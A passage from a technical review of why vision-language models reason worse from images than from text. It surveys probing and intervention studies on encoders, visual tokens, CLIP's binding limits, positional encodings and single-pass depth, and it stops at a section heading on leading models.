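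Training on text helps only a little with images. When Lau and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-1B on typed mathematics problems, its score on printed ones rose from 37.3% to 40.2%, but its score on MathVerse, a test with geometric diagrams, stayed at about 25%. Hua and colleagues found that extra training on text widened the gap between Qwen2-VL-7B's scores with words and with pictures from 23.2 to 26.8 points. Training on the same examples with pictures in place of some words narrowed the gap to 16.7 points.

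The best results come from training that connects text and image versions of the same problems. Sun and colleagues had a model work through typed problems, then trained it to produce the same working from images of those problems. Its scores on images rose to match or exceed its scores on text, and it also improved on tests outside the training. Lau and colleagues selected problems that a model had solved as text but failed as images, then rewarded it for solving the images. Although the training images showed only printed text, the models also improved on diagrams, charts and a test of spatial reasoning for robots. So at least some of their errors on diagrams must have had a cause other than failing to see lines and shapes.

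### Weak perception, habit or poor alignment

The simplest explanation is that models perceive images poorly, and it fits natural pictures and video best. Models do much worse with a photograph of a thing than with an image of its printed name, and they struggle to tell two stages of an assembly apart even when no text is involved. Poor perception doesn't explain the gap on printed problems, which models can transcribe and then solve.

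A second explanation is that models have learned to rely on text and general knowledge because that usually works. SpatialEval gave some early support for this. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 20 points higher with only a full text description of a grid than with both the description and the image. In the tests with altered animals, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference to the errors, so recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the usual answer.

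The third explanation is poor alignment between visual tokens and words. The language model may be able to copy out a problem from visual tokens without applying the reasoning it would apply to typed words. Lau and colleagues favour this explanation, and the success of training that pairs images with text reasoning supports it. But that training also teaches a model to write out its working for images instead of answering too quickly, so the improvement may not come from better alignment.

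Comparing answers with equally long working would help to separate the two explanations. If the gap disappeared, habit would be enough to explain it. Lau and colleagues found that length does not account for their gap, which supports alignment as the cause, but that gap is only a few points in the strongest models they tested. For printed text, either cause would be at most a limit of the training recipe, since a modest amount of further training removes most or all of the loss without changing the architecture. Nobody in these studies achieved the same for video of furniture assembly, where the models' perception is weaker to begin with.

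## Is the visual information lost, or present and unused?

In the open models whose internals researchers have examined, the information needed for the right answer is often present, but the language model fails to use it. This is clearest for colours, counts and matching points between pictures. Encoders also lose some information, mainly detail finer than a patch. These experiments need access to a model's internals, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

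Whether the visual information is lost or unused determines what developers should repair. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when the traffic light in the picture is red. Developers need a better encoder if the encoder never recorded the colour. But if the colour reached the language model, the fault lies in that model or its training, and a new encoder would change little. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two faults apart.

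### What a probe can and cannot show

To build a probe, researchers run pictures with known answers through a model and save its internal numbers at one stage, such as the encoder's output. They leave the model itself unchanged. They then train the probe to predict the answers from those numbers, and test it on new pictures. The simplest kind computes

ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the list of numbers, ŷ is the predicted fact, and W and b are weights that the probe learns.

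If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the fact is present in a form that is easy to extract. Ease of extraction matters because every visible fact is present in the pixels, and a powerful enough probe could work it out from those. A large probe may therefore succeed by doing the visual processing itself.

A probe can also succeed by learning which answer is most common. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on shuffled answers or by removing the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how models compare two images, cites evidence that probes can overstate a model's reliance on an image unless researchers also run the test without the image.

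A failed probe is even weaker evidence. BedBench, a test from October 2026, uses objects built from coloured blocks. Its designers first trained a probe on the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, using about 80 objects and the average of all the patches in each view. This probe recovered the block count for every colour in only 1.5% of the objects. A probe that trained on 800 objects and could weigh patches separately did so in 61.7%. Both probes used the same encoder, so the first one failed because it was too weak, not because the information was missing.

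Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether its answer changes.

### Pictures that CLIP confuses

The best-known case for lost information is *Eyes Wide Shut?*, published in January 2024, when most open models used CLIP as their encoder. The researchers looked for pairs of clearly different pictures that CLIP turns into nearly the same numbers. They kept pairs whose similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

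They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 scored below 25% on the pairs, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored more than 50 points below people.

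The questions fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the groups where CLIP did badly, with a correlation above 0.7. The researchers also tested larger CLIP-style encoders and concluded that size and data helped with only two groups, colour and condition. But their results also show a gain on viewpoint, where the original CLIP encoder got 2 of 15 pairs right and a newer one called SigLIP got 8. On orientation, none of the ten encoders got more than 4 of 15.

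This is good evidence that CLIP represents some differences poorly, but weaker evidence that those differences never reach the language model. CLIP's similarity score compares two pictures using one list of numbers for each. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 lists per picture, one for each patch, and these may preserve a difference that the single list obscures. Even at a similarity of 0.95, the two pictures' lists differ slightly, and a later stage could learn to detect that difference. The correlation covers only nine groups, and some of them may be hard for any model.

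### Encoders that outperform their own models

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with the vision encoders inside them. They connected each of four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, to the same language model. They left the encoders unchanged, so any drop in score from the encoder alone to the combined model had to come from a later stage.

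In one task, a picture of an animal has a dot on one leg, and a picture of a different animal has four lettered dots. The full model is asked in words which letter marks the same part of the body. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its features for the patch under the first dot with its features for the patches under the four lettered dots, and chose the closest match. This comparison requires no training, so the result can't be due to something a probe learned. Of the six tasks, only depth needed a trained probe.

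| Task, with CLIP as encoder | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match a point after a change of light or angle | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Say which object is nearer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 25% |
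| Match an art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50% |
| Find the different 3D object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 25–33% |

The vision encoder alone did better than the full model on every task, and on most tasks the full model did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. The largest drop was for DINOv2, which matched 81.9% of points across changes in light or angle when used alone but only 17.0% as part of a full model.

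Fu and colleagues looked for the cause in three places. They repeated the direct comparison at each layer of the language model and found that the useful information generally survived until the last layer. They then tuned the prompt on 1,000 examples of each task, which helped only a little. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks.

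The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers chose a suitable calculation for each task while the model had to infer it from the question. The model may therefore fail partly because it doesn't work out what to compare. Fu and colleagues also caution that today's encoders are not good enough for every task, since people still judge three-dimensional shapes better than encoders do.

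*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by probing the encoder, the connector and the language model's output. The connector preserved most of the visual information, but performance dropped significantly in the final answers. On spatial understanding, however, the final answers were right more often than the probes at earlier stages.

A language model can also improve the visual information it receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about the outlines of objects builds up through the first two thirds of the language model, then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced the mixing of information between image patches in the vision encoder. They found that the language model could largely make up for it,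 so a model with a weak encoder can still answer well.

### Counting coloured blocks

BedBench traces a single failure through the whole model. The model sees two opposite sides of an object made of 10 to 15 connected blocks in 4 to 12 colours. It must count the blocks of each colour, and its answer is marked correct only if every count is right. Thirty people each answered one question, and 28 (93.3%) got it right. The best of the 16 models, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, scored 7.2%.

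The other models BedBench tested were five Qwen3.5 models besides Qwen3.5-27B, three smaller Gemma 4 models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL-A3B, GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested no Claude model, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

Whole answers are hard to get right partly because errors multiply. Without reasoning, the 12 open models counted about one colour in three correctly (32.5%). If their mistakes were independent, the chance of getting k colours right would be

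(1/3)^k

which is 11% for two colours, 1.2% for four and less than 0.05% for the seven or eight colours in a typical object. The measured rate for four colours was 3.7%, higher than the formula predicts because correct counts tend to occur together.

Strict scoring explains only part of the gap, though. By the same arithmetic, people must have counted each colour correctly about 99% of the time to reach 93.3%. Allowing the open models an error of one block on every colour would raise their score only to 20.9%. They usually overcounted, perhaps because they counted blocks visible from both sides twice. Asking about each colour separately made almost no difference, with 33.2% of the counts correct.

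The designers examined Qwen3.5-27B most closely:

| Test | All counts right |
|---|---|
| Model, two views of the 3D object | 3.0% |
| Probe on the visual tokens entering the language model | 65.0% |
| Model, same blocks shown as separate flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Model after fine-tuning, 3D object | 68.6% |

The probe shows that the visual tokens often contain enough information for a complete answer. But the comparison favored the probe, which had trained on 800 objects with known counts, while the model had received no such training. Fine-tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, without changing the encoder or connector, raised its score to slightly above the probe's. The original model therefore failed mainly because its language model hadn't learned to read these counts from the visual tokens.

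The flat tiles show that the model can count a dozen coloured things and write down the result. Most of its errors on the tiles came from calling one gold block yellow. If we treat gold and yellow as the same colour, it scores 89.8% with the tiles and 6.0% with the 3D pictures. In the 3D pictures, blocks can hide one another and the model has to combine two views. The tiles remove both difficulties, so they don't show which matters more.

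Fine-tuning did not teach the model to use its counts to answer other questions. When asked which colours were the most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when it received its own counts as text. For objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, it was right 40.8% of the time from the pictures and 99.4% from the text. The model could extract the counts and reason from them, but it often failed to do both together when the question didn't ask for counts.

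Three of the models also took the tests without pictures. None of them got a full set of colour counts right, so correct answers on that task must depend on the pictures. Other BedBench tasks are easier to guess. The best model beat people at judging whether an object had a column above a certain height (90.0% against 63.3%), but always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.0%. Without pictures, all three models always answered "three" when asked how many floors were visible, and scored 43%. In a multiple-choice question about the total number of blocks, the right answer was always the third option, and Gemma 4 31B scored 78.0% on that question with the pictures and 100% without them.

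### Copying a grid of colours

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses flat images in which nothing overlaps. A model receives a grid of coloured squares and a key, such as white for 0, red for 1 and blue for 2, and must write out the grid as numbers.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini: grids / cells right | Gemini 3 Flash: grids / cells right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 97.3% / 99.9% | 99.0% / 100.0% |
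| 9 × 9 | 0% / 65.6% | 97.3% / 100.0% |
| 12 × 12 | 0% / 41.5% | 69.7% / 99.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 0% / 33.7% | 0% / 87.8% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a sudden collapse in accuracy as grids get larger. For Gemini 3 Flash, the scoring exaggerates the collapse, because a 20 × 20 grid has 400 cells and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-5-mini's collapse is real, since it gets nearly every cell right at 6 × 6 but a third of them wrong at 9 × 9.

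The researchers also trained probes on the encoders of two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Both probes read every cell of a 32 × 32 grid correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B got only 35% of the cells right in a 12 × 12 grid with three colours, where guessing would give 33%. In both models, accuracy generally falls from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write out the numbers. They seem to lose track of their position in the grid as the answer gets longer. A probe avoids this problem because it predicts the whole grid at once.

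On denser grids, the encoders lose information too. The picture is 512 pixels wide and each patch is 16, so a 32 × 32 grid puts one cell in each patch, while a 64 × 64 grid puts four. At 64 × 64, the probes read only 54.8% of the cells from Qwen's encoder and 69.3% from InternVL's. Cells that cross a border between patches are harder to recover than cells inside one, so a detail's position matters as well as its size. Each encoder also has blind spots that stay in the same places whatever the grid size.

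A larger encoder doesn't necessarily help. On a 48 × 48 grid, the probe read 81.6% of the cells from the encoder in the smaller Qwen3-VL models, but only 72.3% from the bigger encoder in the larger models. Enlarging the picture would spread each cell over more patches, but would also require more visual tokens.

### Two signals for left and right

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, changed the internal numbers of five open models to see which numbers affect the answer. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row, and the model has to name the colour of the square to the left or right of another. This requires linking each colour with a position, which researchers call binding.

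Probes showed that the visual tokens already contain the order of the squares when they leave the encoder and connector. The signal appears in the tokens for the squares and also in strips of the empty background that line up with each square.

To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers swapped the left and right positions in the visual tokens while keeping the colours the same. When they swapped positions only in the tokens for the squares, the answer usually didn't change. When they also swapped them in the background strips, the model named the square on the opposite side. The model therefore uses the encoder's position signal, much of which is in the background.

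The language model can also work out the order of the objects itself. Cui and colleagues removed the order from the visual tokens by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers of the language model now changed the answer, which shows that the model had built its own record of the order in those tokens. This record is mainly a backup, since the encoder's signal dominates when present.

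In photographs, the encoder's signal is often present but too weak. The researchers strengthened it by adding the patterns that their probes had learned to every visual token:

new token = old token + α × position pattern

Here α sets the strength. The method adds the patterns for all positions everywhere, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%. The method corrected 54.5% of the model's mistakes, while adding random patterns corrected only 13.1%. For Gemma 3 4B, the method corrected 40.2% and random patterns 9.6%. The researchers chose α separately for each question, which probably inflates these results, but the gains persisted when they chose it beforehand on other pictures.

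In these errors, the visual information was not lost, because a probe could find it and strengthening it helped. But the language model failed to use it partly because the signal from the encoder was weak, so improving either the encoder or the language model might help.

### Which failures fit which explanation

At least in small models, most errors about the simple properties of objects occur because the model fails to use visual information it has. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material and shape of things in more than 6,000 photographs. Using a probe, they found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

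A probe sometimes finds evidence that isn't there, so they also calculated a minimum. They compared its results on the original pictures with results on versions that hid the evidence, for example by blurring the object. Suppose the probe finds nothing in 30% of the errors, and in 75% of the same cases after blurring. The share of errors that are failures of use is then at least

1 − 0.30 / 0.75 = 60%

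provided that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing. The actual minimums were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. As a further check, the researchers increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. *Seeing but Not Believing* also reports that models often attend to the right part of the picture even when they answer wrongly.

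Captions often mention colours and materials, so an encoder trained on captions is likely to learn to record them. We can't assume it also learns to record the direction of a flag or the gap between two cars.

Models also seem to have visual information about unfamiliar shapes but use it poorly. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match things much better when they have names, although probes find enough information in both cases. It proposes that the language model turns each picture into a name and then compares the names, so it has little to compare when a shape has no name. The mistakes about dogs with extra legs probably also come from poor use of visual information.

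Lost information better explains errors on tiny details, such as cells smaller than a patch or small print in a downscaled photograph. It may also explain some errors about orientation, which the older CLIP-style encoders handled badly and current models still often get wrong. But those encoders are at least two years old, and probing newer ones on the same questions would show whether they still lose this information.

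For the tangled lines that lead to the recycling bins, there is a third possibility besides lost or unused information. The encoder may preserve every crossing, but the model may never work out the answer because no part of it follows the line from one piece to the next. A probe that identified the right bin might have learned to trace the line itself, so it would be more informative to probe only for which pieces connect at a single crossing. If that probe succeeded where the model still chose the wrong bin, the fault would lie in following the line or in using the result.

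## Does the architecture set a limit?

Some parts of vision-language models have real limits, but no one has yet shown from the architecture that the whole design has one. CLIP reduces a picture to a single list of numbers to score it against a caption, and that score barely distinguishes a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. But models that answer in text receive much more than that single list. The order in which the language model reads image patches seems to have little effect on how well it tells left from right, at least in the open models researchers have tested. The hardest limit to dispute is on how much a model can work out in one pass, but a model can get around it by writing down intermediate steps.

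### One list of numbers for a whole picture

CLIP represents a picture and a caption as one vector each (a list of numbers, scaled to length 1) and compares the two by their angle. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no amount of training could make this work properly. The vectors would have to represent which objects are in a picture, which attributes belong to which object, where the objects are, and negation. According to the paper's proof, vectors that represent the objects correctly must fail at the other three.

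Take a picture of a red cube to the left of a blue sphere, and ignore the colours for now. The picture's vector should be close to the vectors for a cube and a sphere and far from those for everything else. The point that does this best lies halfway between the two:

cube and sphere = (cube + sphere) / |cube + sphere|

Colour can shift an object's vector only a little, because a red cube has to stay closer to a blue cube than to a sphere. Shifting each object towards the word for its colour gives

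red cube = (1 − δ) cube + p red

blue sphere = (1 − δ) sphere + q blue

where δ, p and q set the size of the shift. The picture with both objects is the sum, apart from scaling:

(1 − δ)(cube + sphere) + p red + q blue

If each colour suits both shapes equally well, the vectors for a blue cube and a red sphere add up to the same total as those for a red cube and a blue sphere. The two pictures then have the same vector, so every caption is equally close to both.

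"Left of" causes a similar conflict. Suppose two pictures have an object in the same place, and a third has the same relation between its objects as the first. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the small parts of the three vectors that record layout, Kang and colleagues derive

e₁ · e₂ = −e₁ · e₃

so the first picture can only become more similar to one of the others by becoming less similar to the other. For negation, they derive that "no cube" must point in the opposite direction to "cube". But then "no cube" and "no sphere" are exactly as similar as "cube" and "sphere", because (−a) · (−b) = a · b. They should be much more similar than that, since both are true of almost any picture.

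This would be a strict limit of one part of the model, which neither more captions nor a bigger encoder could remove. But the proof has a gap. Its conditions are inequalities, such as a picture of a cube and a sphere being closer to "cube" than to "cat", yet it places each picture's vector at the single best point. A vector slightly away from that point would still satisfy the inequalities, and the offset could encode which colour goes with which shape. The paper shows that random noise doesn't change the result, but an offset that encodes the pairing wouldn't be random.

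Measurements suggest that real vectors record some of the pairing, in a form that can't be detected by measuring angles between vectors. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made pictures of 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape, and trained probes to find which combinations were present. They used DINOv2, the encoder trained on images alone, which produces a summary vector and a list of numbers for each patch.

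| What the probe reads | Information about the objects recovered | The same, beyond what the colours and shapes present reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Comparing a picture with a fixed caption by angle is a linear reading, so 0.8% is the figure closest to Kang and colleagues' case. The figure comes from DINOv2, and the exact numbers for CLIP may differ, but their argument seems right in practice even if the proof has gaps.

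The last row of the table matters most for models that answer in text, because their language models typically receive the visual tokens rather than the summary vector. The tokens on the left can encode "red" and "cube", while those on the right encode "blue" and "sphere". The proof doesn't apply here because the model doesn't have to add these tokens together.

Kang and colleagues' own remedy works the same way. They left CLIP's encoders unchanged, compared every image patch with every word, and trained a small network on the resulting map. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp, a test of simple spatial relations (chance is 25%), and from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of matching colours to objects (chance is 50%). The network also used fixed codes for words like "left of", so the patch comparisons account for only part of the gain.

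*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how 11 models that generate text keep track of position. The researchers placed objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid and recorded the model's internal numbers for the object's name in the question. They then subtracted the average over all cells, which left a pattern that depended on location. They call this pattern a spatial ID. When they added the pattern for the opposite location, the typical model reversed 64.6% of its left-right answers, compared with 29.5% for random changes of the same size. So these models link each object to a location, which CLIP's score can't do.

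CLIP's training may still do some harm, because it scores only the summary vector and doesn't directly train the patch vectors to keep details. In slides on the 2026 study, Kang and colleagues trace LLaVA's errors about location to its vision encoder, and a Llama model's to the transfer of spatial information from picture to words. If the training objective did weaken the encoder, that would be a limit of the training, not the architecture.

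### Reading a picture as one line

The language model receives the patches row by row. In a grid of 24 by 24, counting from zero, the patch in row r and column c has the place

i = 24r + c

The patch in row 10 and column 5 is number 245. Its neighbour on the right is 246, but its neighbour below is 269. Patches 263 and 264 are next to each other in the line, although they are at opposite edges of the picture. *C^2ROPE* (2026), which proposes a different position code, calls this a loss of spatial locality.

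These distances matter because most language models mark position with a rotary code, which rotates each token's numbers by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence. The attention between two tokens therefore depends on both their content and how far apart they are. A model can learn that "24 places later" means "directly below" only if every picture has the same width. If it accepts pictures of any shape, the patch below might be 24 places later in one picture and 40 in the next.

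A two-dimensional code avoids this. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) explains that the code splits each token's numbers into two halves and rotates one according to the column and the other according to the row. A patch is then always one row away from the patch below it.

Alam and colleagues tested both this code and the choice of encoder by comparing versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same language model and training data. They used four encoders, each with and without two-dimensional codes: CLIP; SigLIP and SigLIP2, which also learn mainly by matching pictures to texts; and AIMv2, which learns by generating image patches and text. The table shows the two most informative encoders and, for comparison, Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger open model of similar size.

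| Test | CLIP | CLIP, 2D code | AIMv2 | AIMv2, 2D code | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (pictures that CLIP confuses) | 57.7% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 56.0% | 77.0% |
| CV-Bench 2D (position and counting) | 49.0% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 75.4% |
| TallyQA (counting) | 70.7% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| GQA (relations and attributes) | 33.2% | 34.4% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 55.8% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 89.1% |
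| TopViewRS (maps from above) | 38.4% | 28.3% | 33.9% | 33.8% | 45.6% |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 46.8% | 29.0% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 89.1% |

In January, Alam and colleagues concluded that these changes can improve spatial reasoning on several tests. The March version, *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, makes a weaker claim and describes the effect of two-dimensional codes as mixed. Even that overstates the benefit, since across the four encoders and seven tests, the codes raised 11 scores and lowered 17. With every encoder, they improved results on VSR but worsened them on both counting tests. Switching from CLIP to AIMv2 made a large difference on CountBenchQA, yet CLIP did better on four of the seven tests.

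Qwen2.5-VL uses two-dimensional codes and is far ahead of all the variants. But it also has a different encoder and different training data, so its lead is only weak evidence that the codes help.

The codes may have done badly here because they were added after LLaVA's language model had already learned from text to use positions along a single line. Alam and colleagues plan to check whether the two kinds of position code conflict. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another possible reason. A two-dimensional code gives patches useful positions relative to one another, but it also sets a distance between each word and each patch, even though words have no row or column. With ordinary rotary codes, developers can't remove the second effect and keep the first, because a code that places a word equally far from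 all patches in every direction it measures can't tell the patches' positions apart either.

Liu and colleagues got around this by using one set of coordinates when patches attend to patches and another when words attend to patches. Encoding the positions of patches relative to each other helped models locate objects precisely, but encoding positions between words and patches added little and sometimes did harm.

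### Where left and right come from

The flattening argument depends on the language model having to work out the layout from the order of the tokens. But the encoder applies its own position codes before the language model receives anything. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested whether token order or the encoder's position codes matter. They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the position codes, so that a patch on the left carried the code of a patch on the right. The table shows how many answers changed among questions the model had answered correctly for both the original picture and a mirrored copy.

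| What they mirrored | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns in the encoder (left-right questions) | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Columns in the language model (left-right questions) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Rows in the encoder (up-down questions) | 51.4% | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| Rows in the language model (up-down questions) | 12.1% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Mirroring the order of the tokens from left to right, while each kept its code, altered at most 2.9% of the left-right answers. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, reorderings that had nothing to do with left and right altered slightly more, up to 4.4%, so even these few changes probably come from disruption. InternVL3 provides the fairest test of the flattening argument, because its language model uses a plain one-line code. The argument predicts more trouble with up and down than with left and right, but the 2B version answered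 78.3% of up-down questions correctly and only 72.1% of left-right ones. (Up-down questions may be easier to guess, since lamps are usually above tables.)

Some of the answers changed because of disruption rather than the mirroring itself. Randomly rearranging the columns also changed 19% to 50% of answers when the two objects stayed in order, and 60% to 74% when their order was reversed. Still, the contrast between the encoder and the language model is large. When Cui and colleagues completely removed the encoder's column code, left-right accuracy in the models they tested fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

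So flattening does little harm to a model's ability to tell left from right as long as one encoder has processed the whole picture. But InternVL3-2B's left-right accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7% when the researchers split each picture into two tiles, and fell further when they swapped the tiles. No encoder had processed both halves together, so the language model had to rely on the order of the tiles. Models that cut large pictures into tiles may therefore have more trouble telling left from right when objects are in different tiles, although a shrunken copy of the whole picture should help.

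These results also weaken part of the broader case in *Where's the Chicken?*, a 2026 ICLR essay, which argues that the numbers describing what a patch shows are much larger than those marking where it is, so content obscures position. To illustrate this, its authors shuffled the visual tokens in Qwen3-VL and got almost the same caption. But the encoder has already written position into the tokens by that stage, and shuffling doesn't erase it. A caption that lists a chick and a blue bonnet also hardly needs the layout. Shuffling does matter on some tasks. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which it sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on an artificial test without such shortcuts.

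The essay concludes that spatial failures persist despite larger models and more data because of the architecture and the training objective. Its main example is a hidden-object puzzle in which Gemini 3 Pro found a golden ring but placed it to the right of a doghouse instead of below it. One mistake by one model can't show that scale doesn't help. Several remedies the essay discusses also leave the architecture unchanged. One redirects the model's attention while it answers, without any training, and improved results by up to 50% on part of What'sUp. Another trains a CLIP-style encoder to match text with regions of a picture as well as the whole picture. If such remedies worked well enough, that would mean the failures come from how models are trained and run rather than from their architecture.

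A better architectural point in the essay is that position codes have rows and columns but no depth. Kang and colleagues' spatial IDs also lack depth. When the researchers moved an object's ID sideways, the model's answers about which object was near or far changed too. This resembles the flag and stop sign mistakes, where models seemed to confuse the flat picture with the scene it showed.

But a photograph has no depth axis either, and people judge depth from what it shows. An encoder can also infer depth without an axis for it, though this is harder than reading it directly. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, CLIP's patch features were enough to tell which of two objects was nearer 85% of the time.

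### Which colour belongs to which shape

A person who glances at a green square and a red circle will sometimes report a red square. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction, and the general difficulty of keeping each object's features together is the binding problem. People mostly avoid these mistakes by attending to one object at a time, but they make them when they have to answer quickly.

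According to one theory, any system that reuses its features faces this problem. Describing 8 colours and 8 shapes separately takes 16 features, while a separate code for each combination takes 64. Adding 8 sizes raises these numbers to 24 and 512. Sharing features also lets a system recognise a purple cube when it has only seen purple spheres and red cubes. But it causes interference when several objects use the same features at once.

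Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for signs of this in GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models were always right when they had to find a green circle among red circles, even with 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as more were added. Both tasks had the same number of objects, so that can't explain the difference. People show a similar pattern, in that they notice the odd colour at once but have to search for the green L.

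The models also counted well up to about five objects and much worse with six or more. People can take in about four to six objects at a glance and have to count beyond that. The models did best when all the objects had different colours and shapes, which makes the objects harder to confuse with one another.

In a third task, the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the groups of objects in each scene whose features could be wrongly combined. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X that wasn't there. The models made more errors on scenes with more of these groups.

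No people took these tests, so the human side of the comparison comes from earlier experiments, many of which measured response time rather than accuracy. Similar curves can have different causes, and all four models are now more than two years old. But newer work on open models supports the same explanation. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents colour and shape largely as shared features, and that its attention is drawn mainly to distractors that match the target in either colour or shape.

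The encoder probably preserves the pairing, at least with simple shapes. In Huang and colleagues' test, DINOv2's patches kept 92% of the information. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that vision-language models use an object's location to link its features, and that binding errors occur when this mechanism fails. Some of the remaining left-right errors in Cui and colleagues' study may have a similar cause. In most of these errors, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about, as if both the cube and the sphere were on the left.

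If this explanation is right, the limit applies to handling many similar objects at once. People have the same limit and get around it by looking again, so it would be a serious obstacle only for a model that couldn't do the equivalent.

### How much fits into one pass

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Steps that depend on one another have to happen in successive layers, so for any given model, some tasks need more steps than a single pass allows, and training cannot change that. Following the line from the plastic cup to its bin looks like such a task, because finding where the line goes after the tenth crossing requires knowing where it left the ninth.

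The limit still allows a model, in principle, to solve the bins in one pass. Suppose the token for each piece of the line stores a pointer to the next piece. In the following layer, each token can copy the pointer stored in the token it points to, so that it points two pieces ahead. The distance doubles with each layer, reaching 2ᵏ pieces after k layers. A line that runs through 200 patches would need eight such layers, since 2⁸ = 256, and current models have dozens. But training would have to find this method, and predicting captions does little to encourage it.

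Writing down intermediate results is easier to learn and has no such limit. If one pass allows D successive steps, a model that writes T tokens before answering can take up to about D × T steps. When tracing a line, for example, it can write down the current point and direction, then continue from there in the next pass. Chen and colleagues consider words too coarse for matching shapes, but coordinates can be as precise as the task requires.

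Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this on tasks that require binding. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another, the pointing model, to first write the coordinates, colour and shape of objects one by one. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. When the test pictures contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the pointing model still did well. In the counting task, both models trained on pictures with at most 10 objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct model's accuracy dropped to 0%, while the pointing model still counted well.

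The direct model had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only on pictures like those in training. That doesn't prove one pass is too short to count to 11. The pointing model also had richer training, because its examples described individual objects, not just the answer. The pointing model still generalised better on real photographs, but both models struggled there even with the numbers they had trained on.

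In models like LLaVA-1.5, the encoder processes the picture once, before the model writes the first word of its answer. As the model writes out its reasoning, it can go back to the same visual tokens, but it can't recover a detail that they don't contain. A tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture can recover the detail, because the encoder then produces new tokens for that part.

### What is known about the leading models

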